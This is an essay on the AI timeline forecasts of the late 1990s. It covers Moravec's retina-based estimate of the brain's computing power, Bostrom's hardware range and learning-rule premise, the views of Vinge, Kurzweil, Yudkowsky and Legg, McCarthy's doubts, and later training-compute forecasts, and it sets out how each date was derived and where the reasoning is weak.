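# Expected breakthroughs and AI timelines: the forecasts of the late 1990s and how they turned out

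## What people were forecasting in the late 1990s, and why dates returned

In the late 1990s, a few futurists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers predicted when machines would become as intelligent as people. Most of their dates fell between about 2020 and 2035. Some based their dates on the growth of computing power, and others on a discovery they thought was near. Other people, including John McCarthy, a founder of the field, thought AI still needed new ideas and that nobody could predict when they would come. Prominent researchers had also predicted dates in the 1950s and 1960s, but had then mostly stopped.

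### The terms

Human-level machine intelligence is the ability of a machine to do most intellectual work about as well as people do. Authors define it differently. McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, a revision of a 1998 preprint (McCarthy, 1998), asked for programs that "can solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as humans". Toby Walsh, in a 2017 survey that appears in the wiki page *Timeline of AI timelines*, asked when computers would perform human professions as well as people. "Artificial general intelligence", now the usual name for much the same thing, probably dates from a 1997 text by Mark Gubrud.

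Superintelligence is a higher bar than human-level intelligence. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no single person can, they are not intellects. Nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example. Some forecasters of the 1990s predicted when human-level machines would arrive, and others predicted when superhuman ones would. Bostrom expected little time to pass between the two, but a comparison of forecasts has to keep them separate.

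A timeline is a forecast of when human-level machine intelligence will arrive, ideally given as probabilities over dates. The experts polled by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in 2012 and 2013, for example, collectively gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. Their median date was therefore 2040, which left an even chance that it would arrive later, perhaps much later. The best-known forecasters of the 1990s usually named a year, a decade or a range instead of giving probabilities.

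This makes it easy to run together the claims that machine intelligence is possible by 2030, that it is likely by 2030, and that the hardware for it will exist by 2030. Bostrom's paper is a real case in which they come apart. He thought that computers with the brain's processing power would probably exist before 2025. He also set out "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the century, which amounts to calling it a serious possibility by 2033. Ten years later, in a postscript of March 2008, he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, and that he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. He was confident about the hardware, then, and took the possibility seriously, but he did not think the event likely. (What number he would have given in 1997 is another matter, since he did not give one.)

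### Earlier optimism and the caution after it

AI took shape as a field around the Dartmouth Conference of 1956. Muehlhauser (2016) read several histories of AI for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, and tracked down many of the original predictions. He puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. Some of the founders seem to have thought that human-level intelligence might need only a couple of decades of work. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. These researchers cared about chess because they believed that a few general principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that they could isolate those principles in chess as well as anywhere. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine"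 in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than his first date. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

Muehlhauser also found that people who retell this history often exaggerate it. Simon's most quoted line, from 1960, is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage, he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in flexible work in rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in face-to-face services. That context softens his prediction but doesn't cancel it, because comparative advantage depends on relative productivity. It can make economic sense to leave a job to a person even if a machine could do it.

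The other famous quotation may be invented. In *Life* magazine in 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelt the name of the robot he was writing about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky later said that at the time he had shared McCarthy's "realism", the view that an intelligent system was four to four hundred years away. Muehlhauser could find nobody quoting McCarthy to that effect before 1977, or Minsky before 1981, so Minsky may have been remembering a later opinion. Whether or not the *Life* quotation is real, the sentence Minsky himself published in 1967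 was optimistic.

Not everyone shared the optimists' view. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, to be more optimistic about what computers would do. Pierce replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Two years later, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote that machines smart enough to take over were "a long way in the future", if people ever had to face the problem at all.

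Events supported the sceptics. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it, and the US government cancelled its funding for translation projects. The British government used a 1973 report by James Lighthill to justify ending support for AI research in all but two universities. Historians disagree about how hard the decade was for the field as a whole, but those Muehlhauser read agree that by the early to mid-1970s most AI researchers had begun to see how difficult the problem was and had become wary of optimistic predictions. McCarthy told a reporter in 1977 that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take five to 500 years.

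Money and excitement came back in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to one narrow job. One of them, R1, configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Muehlhauser thinks this boom was about such products and hardly at all about human-level intelligence, though he calls the evidence mixed. Even so, senior scientists warned their colleagues about inflated expectations at a 1984 panel, near the height of the boom, and the phrase "AI winter" comes from that panel. In the same year, Minsky and Roger Schank complained to *Fortune* that the new systems ran largely on twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical, and that real advances would require breakthroughs in programming.

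Hardly anyone published a date for human-level intelligence in these years. The collection of predictions that Muehlhauser examined has three entries between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men estimated the computing power of the human brain and projected when computers would match it, which was also the main method of the 1990s forecasts. Forecasters who used this method in the earlier period had few successes to point to, because the programs of the day could do little. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* adds a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff, who allowed one to fifty years for a general theory of intelligence and another ten or fifteen for a machine built on it.

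### The scene from 1997 to 1999

That changed in the second half of the 1990s. In the novel *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the talking computer HAL becomes operational on 12 January 1997. The MIT Press marked that year by publishing *HAL's Legacy*, a collection in which scientists compared the fiction with what they could build. Yee (1997), in a review of the book, attributed the story's mistakes about AI more to "the predictive failures of the discipline" than to the story's creators. In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match, forty years after Simon had predicted that a computer would do this within ten.

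Deep Blue won in a way that the early researchers had not had in mind. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) describes a machine with 256 special-purpose chess chips that examined 200 million positions a second and looked ahead an average of fourteen half-moves. Its builders did not claim that it was intelligent, but Kasparov, its opponent, reported an "alien intelligence" and at times suspected that people behind the scenes were feeding it ideas.

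Powerful computers were meanwhile becoming cheap enough for ordinary AI laboratories. Moravec estimated that from 1960 to 1990 the typical AI program ran on about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second), while computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful. Researchers had moved to cheaper machines as their funding fell and their numbers grew. After 1990 the power available to a single program doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Programs could now read printed text, and robot vehicles made long road trips. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP found a proof that mathematicians had sought for sixty years. Shops sold dictation software for personal computers, though McCarthy wrote in his article that most people who tried talking to their computers had gone back to the keyboard and mouse.

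Much of the discussion of dates took place outside universities, on internet mailing lists, mainly the Extropians list and later SL4. Their members discussed transhumanism, the use of technology to extend human abilities, and the "singularity", the idea that superhuman intelligence would change the world beyond anyone's power to predict. In March 1998, Bostrom told the Extropians list that Moravec's article was out in the first issue of the *Journal of Transhumanism* (*ANNOUNCEMENT: Moravec paper*), and in August he posted a definition of superintelligence there (*FAQ*). Muehlhauser describes the futurists who gave dates in this period as a relatively tight-knit group, in which even those who stayed off the lists corresponded with people who were on them. This probably helps to explain why dates came back when they did, since several of the new forecasters didn't share the academic researchers'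 embarrassing history. According to Moravec, many of the veterans scoffed at the idea of intelligent machines within decades and thought a few centuries more believable.

The people whose views matter most for the period are these:

- Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, had written about the singularity since 1983. In Vinge (1993), *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He named the years because AI enthusiasts, as the writer Charles Platt had pointed out, had been making claims of this sort for thirty years.
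- Hans Moravec, of the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, expected affordable computers with the power of a brain in the 2020s.
- Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, settled on 2029 in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), mostly on the strength of hardware trends.
- Nick Bostrom was a philosopher at the London School of Economics when he circulated an early version of his paper, Bostrom (1997).
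- Eliezer Yudkowsky, a heavy contributor to the Extropians list who later co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calculated in a 1996 essay that a singularity would come in 2021.
- John McCarthy had founded the Stanford AI project in 1963, by Moravec's account with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. By the 1990s he declined to give a date.
- Marvin Minsky, the optimist of 1967, had by 1981 taken to quoting McCarthy's "four to 400 years".

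### Computing power or discoveries

Moravec had been McCarthy's student, and their disagreement went back to the early 1970s. Moravec (2004) says in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he was working on computer vision and saw that the laboratory's mainframe was far too slow even for that, while McCarthy wrote in many essays that existing computers were sufficient and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Neither changed his view much. The chapter *Power and Presence* in Moravec's 1998 book opens by saying that the growth of computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. McCarthy was still writing in 2007 that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them".

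Moravec took Deep Blue's victory as support for his estimate of how much computing human thought requires. McCarthy saw it as computation substituting for understanding, and he compared the commercial contest in computer chess to geneticists breeding fruit flies for racing.

Bostrom's view fell between these positions. He agreed with McCarthy that ideas were missing, but offered "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would need about fifteen years to learn enough about the brain's basic principles for programmers to copy them. McCarthy wrote that most AI researchers believed the field needed new fundamental ideas, and he concluded from this that nobody could predict the date.

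The forecasters were therefore divided over what AI was missing. If it was computing power, anyone with a chart of computer prices could work out roughly when machines would catch up. If it was one or a few discoveries, predicting the date required some way to tell how near those discoveries were. If it was an unknown number of new ideas, any date was a guess.

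## The view that computing power sets the date

If computing power is what AI lacks, forecasters can predict when machines will become intelligent from how much computing the brain does and how fast the price of that much computing is falling. Moravec had plotted the price of computing back to 1900, so he could read the rate of decline off a graph. The brain's speed in instructions per second is harder to estimate, because forecasters have to infer it from something they can measure.

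### Moravec's calculation

Moravec started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it well, and robot vision programs already did a similar job. A human retina has about 100 million neurons, but only about a million nerve fibres run from it to the brain. Each fibre signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and the retina gets through roughly ten images a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The sum then goes like this:

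- 100 instructions × 1 million detections = 100 million instructions per image.
- 100 million instructions × 10 images a second = 1,000 MIPS for the retina.
- 1,000 MIPS × 100,000, because the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina = 100 million MIPS for the brain, or 10^14 instructions per second.

This comes to only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec accepted that this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. He assumed that very efficient programs could do the job of a group of about a thousand neurons without copying the cells, as vision programs already did for the retina.

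The last multiplication is the most doubtful step. By Moravec's figures, the brain has 100,000 times the retina's volume but only 1,000 times its neurons. If he had scaled by neurons, he would have got 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of his answer. Moravec explained in 2004 that he used volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This assumes that larger neurons do more computing and that the rest of the brain is about as efficient as the retina. Bostrom defended the second assumption. He expected the cortex to have, if anything, more redundancy than the retina, because evolution has presumably optimised a basic task like detecting edges more than higher thought. In that case, scaling up from the retina would overestimate the brain's computing power.

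One of Moravec's two checks on the total used memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) holds about one byte, which is itself a guess, the brain stores 100 million megabytes. Computers have usually had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, so a 100-million-MIPS computer would have about as much memory as a brain.

Moravec's other check used Deep Blue, which examined 200 million chess positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine one position, so Deep Blue was worth about 3 million MIPS for chess, or one-thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, which would explain why the two were so closely matched. This is weak support, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and the one-thirtieth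 comes from dividing Deep Blue's power by the estimate Moravec was checking. If the brain were ten times as powerful as he estimated, the fraction would be one three-hundredth, which would sound just as plausible.

Moravec thought human-like machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000. The largest supercomputers of 1998 ran at a few million MIPS and would pass 100 million within a decade, but they cost tens of millions of dollars. He asked why anyone would tie up such a machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available.

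The computing power that a given sum could buy had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year by the late 1990s. Moravec put the power of a 1997 personal computer costing a few thousand dollars at a little over 100 MIPS. To reach the power he thought necessary, it had to become about a million times faster, which takes twenty doublings. That would take until 2017 at one doubling a year, until 2027 at one every 18 months, and until 2037 at one every two years. Moravec expected cheap machines of this power in the 2020s, and home computers before 2030. His forecast therefore allowed for some slowing from the pace of the late 1990s, but not for a return to doubling every two years.

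Moravec also answered engineers who thought the growth was about to stop. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres across, experienced engineers had written many articles explaining why chips could not get much smaller. Research laboratories already had solutions, which the industry funded and developed when it needed them, and chip progress sped up. Similar warnings appeared in 1996, and he expected the same outcome because laboratories were already testing switches that worked better the smaller they got.

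This method's best feature is its tolerance for large errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power. If Moravec's figure is ten times too low, computers need three or four more doublings to reach the right one, which delays the date by only three to five years. Even the hundredfold gap between estimates from counting neurons and estimates from measuring volume shifts the date by only seven to ten years. An error in the doubling time affects the date more, because it applies to all twenty doublings.

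### Faster machines and better programs

All this gives a date for a computer. To get a date for machine intelligence, Moravec also claimed that AI programs improve about as fast as researchers' computers do.

His evidence came mostly from his own field. With 1 MIPS, a vision program could follow a white line. With 10 MIPS it could track a patch of grey well enough to guide a cruise missile, and with 100 MIPS it could follow a road. He judged that 1,000 MIPS would be enough for a rough three-dimensional sense of space, and 10,000 MIPS for finding objects in clutter. Researchers had already done that last task at 10 MIPS, but each run took about an hour.

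Faster machines also changed how people wrote programs. When computers reached 10 MIPS, programs could read most printed text using detectors that programmers had built by hand for the parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Speech recognition changed in the same way. Sphinx II, which a group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992, learned its word detectors from hundreds of hours of speech by thousands of volunteers.

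On this view, programmers would not have to work out human intelligence piece by piece. Moravec thought genes did not specify it in that detail either. The human genome holds a few billion bits, far too few to specify the connections of 100 billion neurons, so people must learn most of what their brains contain. He expected manufacturers to train programs on large computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as any that would fit in a robot, and then copy the results into many cheaper machines.

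Moravec's longest record was for chess, in which computers went from an infant's rating in 1956 to the world champion's in 1997. He credited a handful of good ideas and careful tuning, but above all a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore. Chess is a favourable example for his view, though, because a chess program can use extra speed to look further ahead and so play better. It's less obvious how a program that holds a conversation should use a machine ten times as fast.

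He expected intelligence to arrive later than the hardware. He compared human abilities to a landscape and computing power to a rising flood. Arithmetic, in the lowlands, was already under water, and the flood was reaching chess and theorem-proving in the foothills. Movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the peaks, which he expected to be submerged "within another half century". That would be around 2050, at least twenty years after his date for the $1,000 computer.

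### Stuck at 1 MIPS

The obvious objection was that after half a century of work, AI had, by Moravec's own account, barely matched an insect. Moravec replied that for thirty of those years, researchers' computers had stayed at 1 MIPS.

Moravec argued that the computing power available to each AI program did not grow because each time computing became ten times cheaper, researchers spent about a tenth as much on a machine. AI laboratories used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s, and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Power began to rise when 1 MIPS cost only $1,000 and there was no reason to buy anything smaller. Moravec attributed some of the delay to habit and to "a lingering opinion that the early machines really should have been powerful enough".

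If matching a brain takes 100 million MIPS, AI researchers worked for thirty years with a hundred-millionth of the computing power they needed. They would have failed whether or not their ideas were good, so their failure is little evidence of how they would do with enough power. Bostrom put this more strongly, writing that the AI project "couldn't possibly have succeeded" in the 1970s, and that the stagnation has little bearing on future success because its cause is gone.

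The argument does weaken the case from past failure, but Bostrom went too far in calling slow computers *the* cause. Even if they were enough to prevent success, there may have been other obstacles that researchers would discover only once computers were fast enough.

Moravec had some evidence on this point, because a few applications kept their access to the largest computers throughout. He named chess, the analysis of satellite images and the search for oil, and said that all of them were doing well. The companies and agencies involved kept their work on satellite images and oil secret, so the only public evidence is from chess, the task where speed helps most. The improvements of the 1990s are better evidence, since reading, speech recognition and driving all advanced once ordinary programs had more power. But new learning methods arrived in the same years, so we can't tell how much the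 methods or the faster machines would have achieved alone. Moravec would say that the methods needed the faster machines, and for Sphinx II he was probably right.

### How Moravec's own dates moved

In a 2004 account, Moravec says that he first estimated the brain's power in the early 1970s by counting its switching operations, and got about a trillion operations per second. By then the cost of a transistor had fallen a hundredfold every decade, from $100 in 1950 to one cent in 1970, and Intel was selling a computer on a chip. In 1974 he calculated that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could wire a million such chips together in about ten years, for a few billion dollars, and that researchers could develop the programs on the machine as it grew. His colleagues thought he greatly overestimated the computing power they needed.

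No such project followed. By the end of the 1970s he was predicting that it would take about twenty years, if people put in as much effort as the weapons laboratories did. By the mid-1980s he had also given up on a dedicated supercomputer. He made the first version of the retina calculation, scaled it up by neuron count to 10 trillion ops, and projected that an affordable computer would reach this by about 2020 or 2030. For his 1998 book he scaled by volume instead, which raised the target to 100 trillion. Computer prices had begun to fall faster, so the date stayed at about 2030.

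In a 1978 paper summarised by AI Impacts, Moravec expected cheap hardware equivalent to a brain in ten years, along with machines that could think as well as a person if software "kept pace". That forecast is much bolder than the twenty years he recalled in 2004, so his recollection is not a perfect record of what he thought in the 1970s.

So his date slipped by about forty years between 1974 and the mid-1980s and then stopped changing. Most of the slip came from a change in who would pay for the computing power. The early dates depended on a government funding a giant machine, while the later ones needed only the ordinary computer market. The hundredfold rise in his estimate of the brain's computing power explains less of the slip, but it is why the fastest supercomputer of 1997, which had passed his original trillion ops, no longer counted as powerful enough.

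People still disagree about what Moravec forecast in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He estimated that a human-like computer would need to perform 10 trillion operations per second. If the trend continued, he wrote, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would reach it by 2030. Yudkowsky's 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* attributes to him a prediction of "strong AI in 2010", but the book's sentence about 2010 is about hardware.

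Moravec's 2010 date was only for hardware, but elsewhere in the book he also forecast intelligent machines. He wrote that in half a century people would work alongside robots with "astonishingly better" reasoning than ours and roughly equal perception and movement, which points to about 2038. The book also has the phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years", meaning by 2028. This more likely refers to computing power, because the date closely fits his forecast for the cheap computer, though some readers take it as a prediction of human-level AI.

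### Bostrom's range

Bostrom took Moravec's 10^14 ops as the least that human-level intelligence would probably need, and worked out an upper figure by counting every signal in the brain. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he gave as 10^17 ops. He thought the true figure could not be much higher and might be much lower, because many neurons often fire together to send one message despite noise.

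The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Bostrom asked when its successors would reach each figure if their speed doubled every 12 or 18 months.

| Power needed (ops) | Doublings needed | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months | Bostrom's dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 6.1 | turn of 2004 | turn of 2007 | 2004 to 2008 |
| 10^17 | 16.0 | end of 2013 | end of 2021 | 2015 to 2024 |
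| 2.5 × 10^17 | 17.3 | spring of 2015 | end of 2023 | 2015 to 2024 |

Exact doublings reach 10^17 ops one to two years earlier than the dates he printed. The unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10^17 gives his dates almost exactly, so he probably used it in the calculation and rounded it only when he wrote it down.

These dates are for the world's best supercomputer. Bostrom allowed up to ten more years before AI researchers would have machines of the same power. He also trusted Moore's law, the steady doubling of computer power, only until about 2012. Beyond that, he wrote, forecasters would have to ask what was physically possible and accept much wider error bars. All his upper dates fall after 2012, so his conclusion that the hardware would probably exist before 2025 depended on the promising chip technologies he described as well as on the trend.

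Later estimates widened the range. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom reported that a calculation based on the early stages of hearing agreed with Moravec's 10^14. But the Blue Brain project, which planned to simulate neurons in great physical detail, would need about 2 × 10^19 ops for a whole brain. Computing power would have to keep doubling for 18 to 26 years to grow from the lower figure to the higher. A tenfold error in the estimate for the brain would shift the predicted date by only a few years, but this gap would shift it by as many years as many of the forecasts covered.

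### Vinge, Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Legg

Vinge wrote in 1993 that progress in hardware had followed "an amazingly steady curve", and he based his range of 2005 to 2030 largely on that trend, without doing a calculation of his own. The range was for greater-than-human intelligence, which he thought might arise in four ways: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Better hardware would help with the first three. He thought that improving people with computers was probably much easier than building a mind from nothing, so his dates are not a forecast of human-level machines alone.

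Vinge also acknowledged how little anyone knew about the brain's computing power. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's hardware in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons did far more computing than generally believed, which might leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If that group was right, Vinge wrote, there might never be a singularity, and hardware growth would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complicated chips.

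(The trend also attracted some odder arguments. AI Impacts lists a 1993 post whose author, Eder, got to 2035 partly by hardware extrapolation and partly by projecting the growth of the human population to a singularity in the same year.)

Kurzweil did more than anyone to popularise the method, first in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and then in his 2005 book. His date of 2029 also depended on software. According to AI Impacts, he believed that the understanding needed to write it was growing exponentially too. Boyers quotes him in *Artificial Intelligence at Human Level by 2029?* as saying that "both the hardware and the software" would be ready by then. This makes his forecast more complete than one about hardware alone, but easier to attack, because nobody has charted understanding the way they have charted computer prices. In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen rejected Kurzweil's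 singularity date of about 2045, mostly because he disagreed about how fast brain science and AI were progressing.

Yudkowsky asked what would happen to the trend once machines were doing the research. The blog post *eliezer s yudkowsky and singularity* reprints the opening of his essay. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of researchers' work. Once human-level AIs do that work, their first doubling takes two years. They then run on the faster computers, so they think twice as fast and finish the next two years' work in one. The doubling after that takes six months, then three, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years, after which the speed would in theory be infinite.

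Yudkowsky put in figures for current computing speeds, the doubling time and the brain's raw power, and wrote that "the numbers match in: 2021". If 2021 marks the end of the process, machines would have reached human level in 2017, and if it marks the start, the process would end in 2025. AI Impacts reads 2021 as the date of the singularity. It is also unclear when he made the prediction. AI Impacts dates the essay to 1996, but the version it lists, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001), is dated May 2001, and he may have revised the numbers in between.

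The shrinking series adds nothing to the evidence for 2021, because it starts only when human-level AI exists, and the date for that comes from an ordinary hardware extrapolation. Yudkowsky (2001) made this point himself in *Re: The Dazzle Effect* in August 2001, after a reader applied the halving to existing computers, starting from an 18-month doubling, and found that the curve would go vertical in March 2004. He replied that the series was "a metaphor, not a projection". The series also assumes that only thinking takes time in making a faster computer, but a researcher who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for somebody to build the chip factory.

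Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, took up the argument from Kurzweil. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that he had formed his view "around 2001" after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He expected computing power and the amount of data in the world to grow exponentially for at least a few decades. Algorithms that could use them would become more valuable, so people would have a strong incentive to look for them and would probably find them. Success would attract more investment in computers and data, which would make better algorithms more valuable still. He also calculated that during the 2020s people should become able to train a program on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he expected this to lead to human-level AI eventually.

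Legg's date of 2028 came later than the reasoning behind it. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) wrote that for the previous ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AI in 2025. That year he tried to assign probabilities to the date. He still thought 2025 was the most likely single year, but his average was 2028 because he gave some weight to the 2030s. He gave a 90% chance that roughly human-level AI would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

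That is a narrow range for such an uncertain event. Carl Shulman commented on the post that anyone so confident needed to explain why equally knowledgeable people disagreed, some of them strongly, like the MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum. Legg answered that very few people followed neuroscience, AI design and the growth of computing together, and that those he had asked gave roughly similar dates. He admitted that he might have chosen them selectively. In the 2023 interview he gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 and said he would not be surprised if it took longer.

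### The right program

All these forecasts face the objection that a computer as powerful as a brain does nothing useful until somebody writes the right program for it. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky, who by then had turned against the method, says the date depends on three factors. Only the availability of computing power follows a steady line on a graph. Forecasters don't know the other two, which include the rate of progress in cognitive science and algorithms, and he argues that not knowing just one of them is enough to invalidate the prediction.

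People who held this view knew that they also needed a program, but they argued that more power makes one easier to find. Legg gave two reasons in 2009, when he already thought that algorithms had replaced hardware as the main problem. A faster computer is a better tool for searching for algorithms, and it can also run less efficient ones. A researcher with a thousand times the necessary power can succeed with a program that wastes nearly all of it. There are probably many more wasteful programs that work than efficient ones, so a wasteful one should be easier to find.

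Faster machines also let researchers find their mistakes sooner and so improve their programs more quickly. At 10 MIPS, Moravec's colleagues waited an hour to see whether a program had found an object in a cluttered scene. He said that much more elaborate experiments had been impossible because "research careers are too short". EQP, the program that proved the sixty-year-old conjecture, ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer.

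Bostrom also replied that programmers could copy the brain's basic principles. That would require a discovery in neuroscience, and the timing of that discovery does not depend on the price of computers.

These replies are good reasons to think that more computing power will bring the program sooner, but they don't establish how much sooner. Vinge expected a lag because he thought writing the software would involve "lots of false starts and experimentation", so intelligent machines would arrive only when computers were substantially more powerful than a brain. AI Impacts records other forecasters who put numbers on the lag. In 1988 Waltz expected brain-equivalent hardware in 2017 and thought human-level AI might take another twenty years. In 2015 Richard Sutton, a leading machine learning researcher, estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, because he gave the software an even chance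 of following within ten years of sufficient hardware. The philosopher David Chalmers was sceptical of the whole approach because the algorithms looked so hard, though he guessed that human-level AI was more likely than not this century.

Sutton's version is the easiest to defend. Yudkowsky is right that a graph can't show how long software will lag behind hardware, but the hardware date still has some use. A forecaster can add a wide range for the software lag to that date and get a wide range of dates for machine intelligence. Yudkowsky's objection does rule out a precise date based on hardware alone.

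### Who uses the method today

Moravec and Bostrom asked how fast a computer must be to run a mind. Several recent forecasters still start from computing power, but they estimate the total number of operations that training will take, because programs now learn most of what they can do and training them takes more computation than running them.

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used several comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She then projected hardware prices, spending and the efficiency of algorithms, and got a median date of 2050. Her method improved on that of the 1990s by giving software progress its own trend line. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, argued that 10^29 operations would probably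 be enough and that somebody would probably do a training run that large by 2040.

That is an enormous amount of computing by the standards of the 1990s. A brain running at Moravec's 10^14 operations per second performs about 10^23 operations in thirty years, so Kokotajlo was allowing a million times that to train one system. A forecast that allows this much computing does not require the program to learn nearly as efficiently as a person.

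Legg has kept his date. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he now applies it to an AI that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects an AI that covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories, to follow three to six years later. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI, also holds a version of the view. In an August 2024 interview, he described AI progress as computing power plus data plus trial and error. He regards GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, as the decisive public evidence for what he calls the "Moravec-Legg-Kurzweil" picture.

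## The view that a near discovery would bring the date forward

Bostrom's date for machine intelligence depended on both computer prices and his guess about when neuroscientists would learn enough about the brain for programmers to copy it. Others at the time reasoned in much the same way but expected the discovery to come from somewhere else.

A forecaster of this kind lists what a human-level machine needs and argues that all but one of the items already exist or will arrive on a known schedule. The forecaster then guesses when somebody will discover the missing item, allows some time to build the machine, and arrives at a date. Someone who thinks the discovery is fifty years away, and then has an idea that makes it look five years away, will at once bring the date forward by forty-five years. The forecast fails if the discovery is late, or if it comes on time but something else turns out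 to be missing.

### Bostrom's two or three learning rules

Bostrom thought that a machine with enough computing power could learn as a child does, by interacting with adults and with objects around it. He did not expect people to write an intelligent program by hand. Besides the hardware, the machine would need sensory input, learning rules, and a suitable starting architecture, meaning the way its artificial neurons are connected before it has learned anything. Engineers could already supply the input with video cameras, microphones and touch sensors, and could add robot limbs and a loudspeaker so that the machine could act. They still had to work out the learning rules and the architecture.

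A learning rule determines how the connections between neurons change with experience. Most practical neural networks of 1997 used backpropagation, which compares the network's answer with the right one and adjusts each connection to reduce the error. Bostrom objected that the brain does not seem to work that way. He also complained that training time grew dramatically with the size of the network, so the method worked well only up to a few thousand neurons, and that somebody had to supply the right answers, which is hard to do outside narrow tasks.

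He preferred Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connection between neurons that are active together and works without being given the right answers. But nobody had explained how it could account for everything the brain learns, such as structured facts in long-term memory. He supposed that the brain also learns from reward, and perhaps in other ways that nobody had discovered. Even so, he thought it plausible that the brain uses very few learning rules, "maybe as few as two or three", and that scientists were not very far from knowing them.

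This is the central premise of Bostrom's forecast, and it has the least support. He cited no study for how many rules there were or how close they were to being discovered. His survey gives some reason to think they were not close, since he believed that the brain did not use the best-known rule and that the most promising one was not enough by itself.

He gave much more evidence about the starting architecture, which he called "a more serious problem". He also described how he could turn out to be wrong. If every mental ability depends on its own complicated inborn circuit, which evolution took aeons to produce, then neuroscientists would have a hopeless amount to copy. He thought this unlikely for several reasons:

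- In a 1988 study of newborn ferrets, Sur and colleagues replaced the normal input to the part of the cortex that handles hearing with input from the eyes. That region developed sensitivity to visual features.
- Schlaggar and O'Leary found in 1991 that visual cortex can take over functions of the cortex that handles touch.
- In people who went blind early in life, Cohen and colleagues found in 1997, the visual cortex can handle touch during the reading of Braille.
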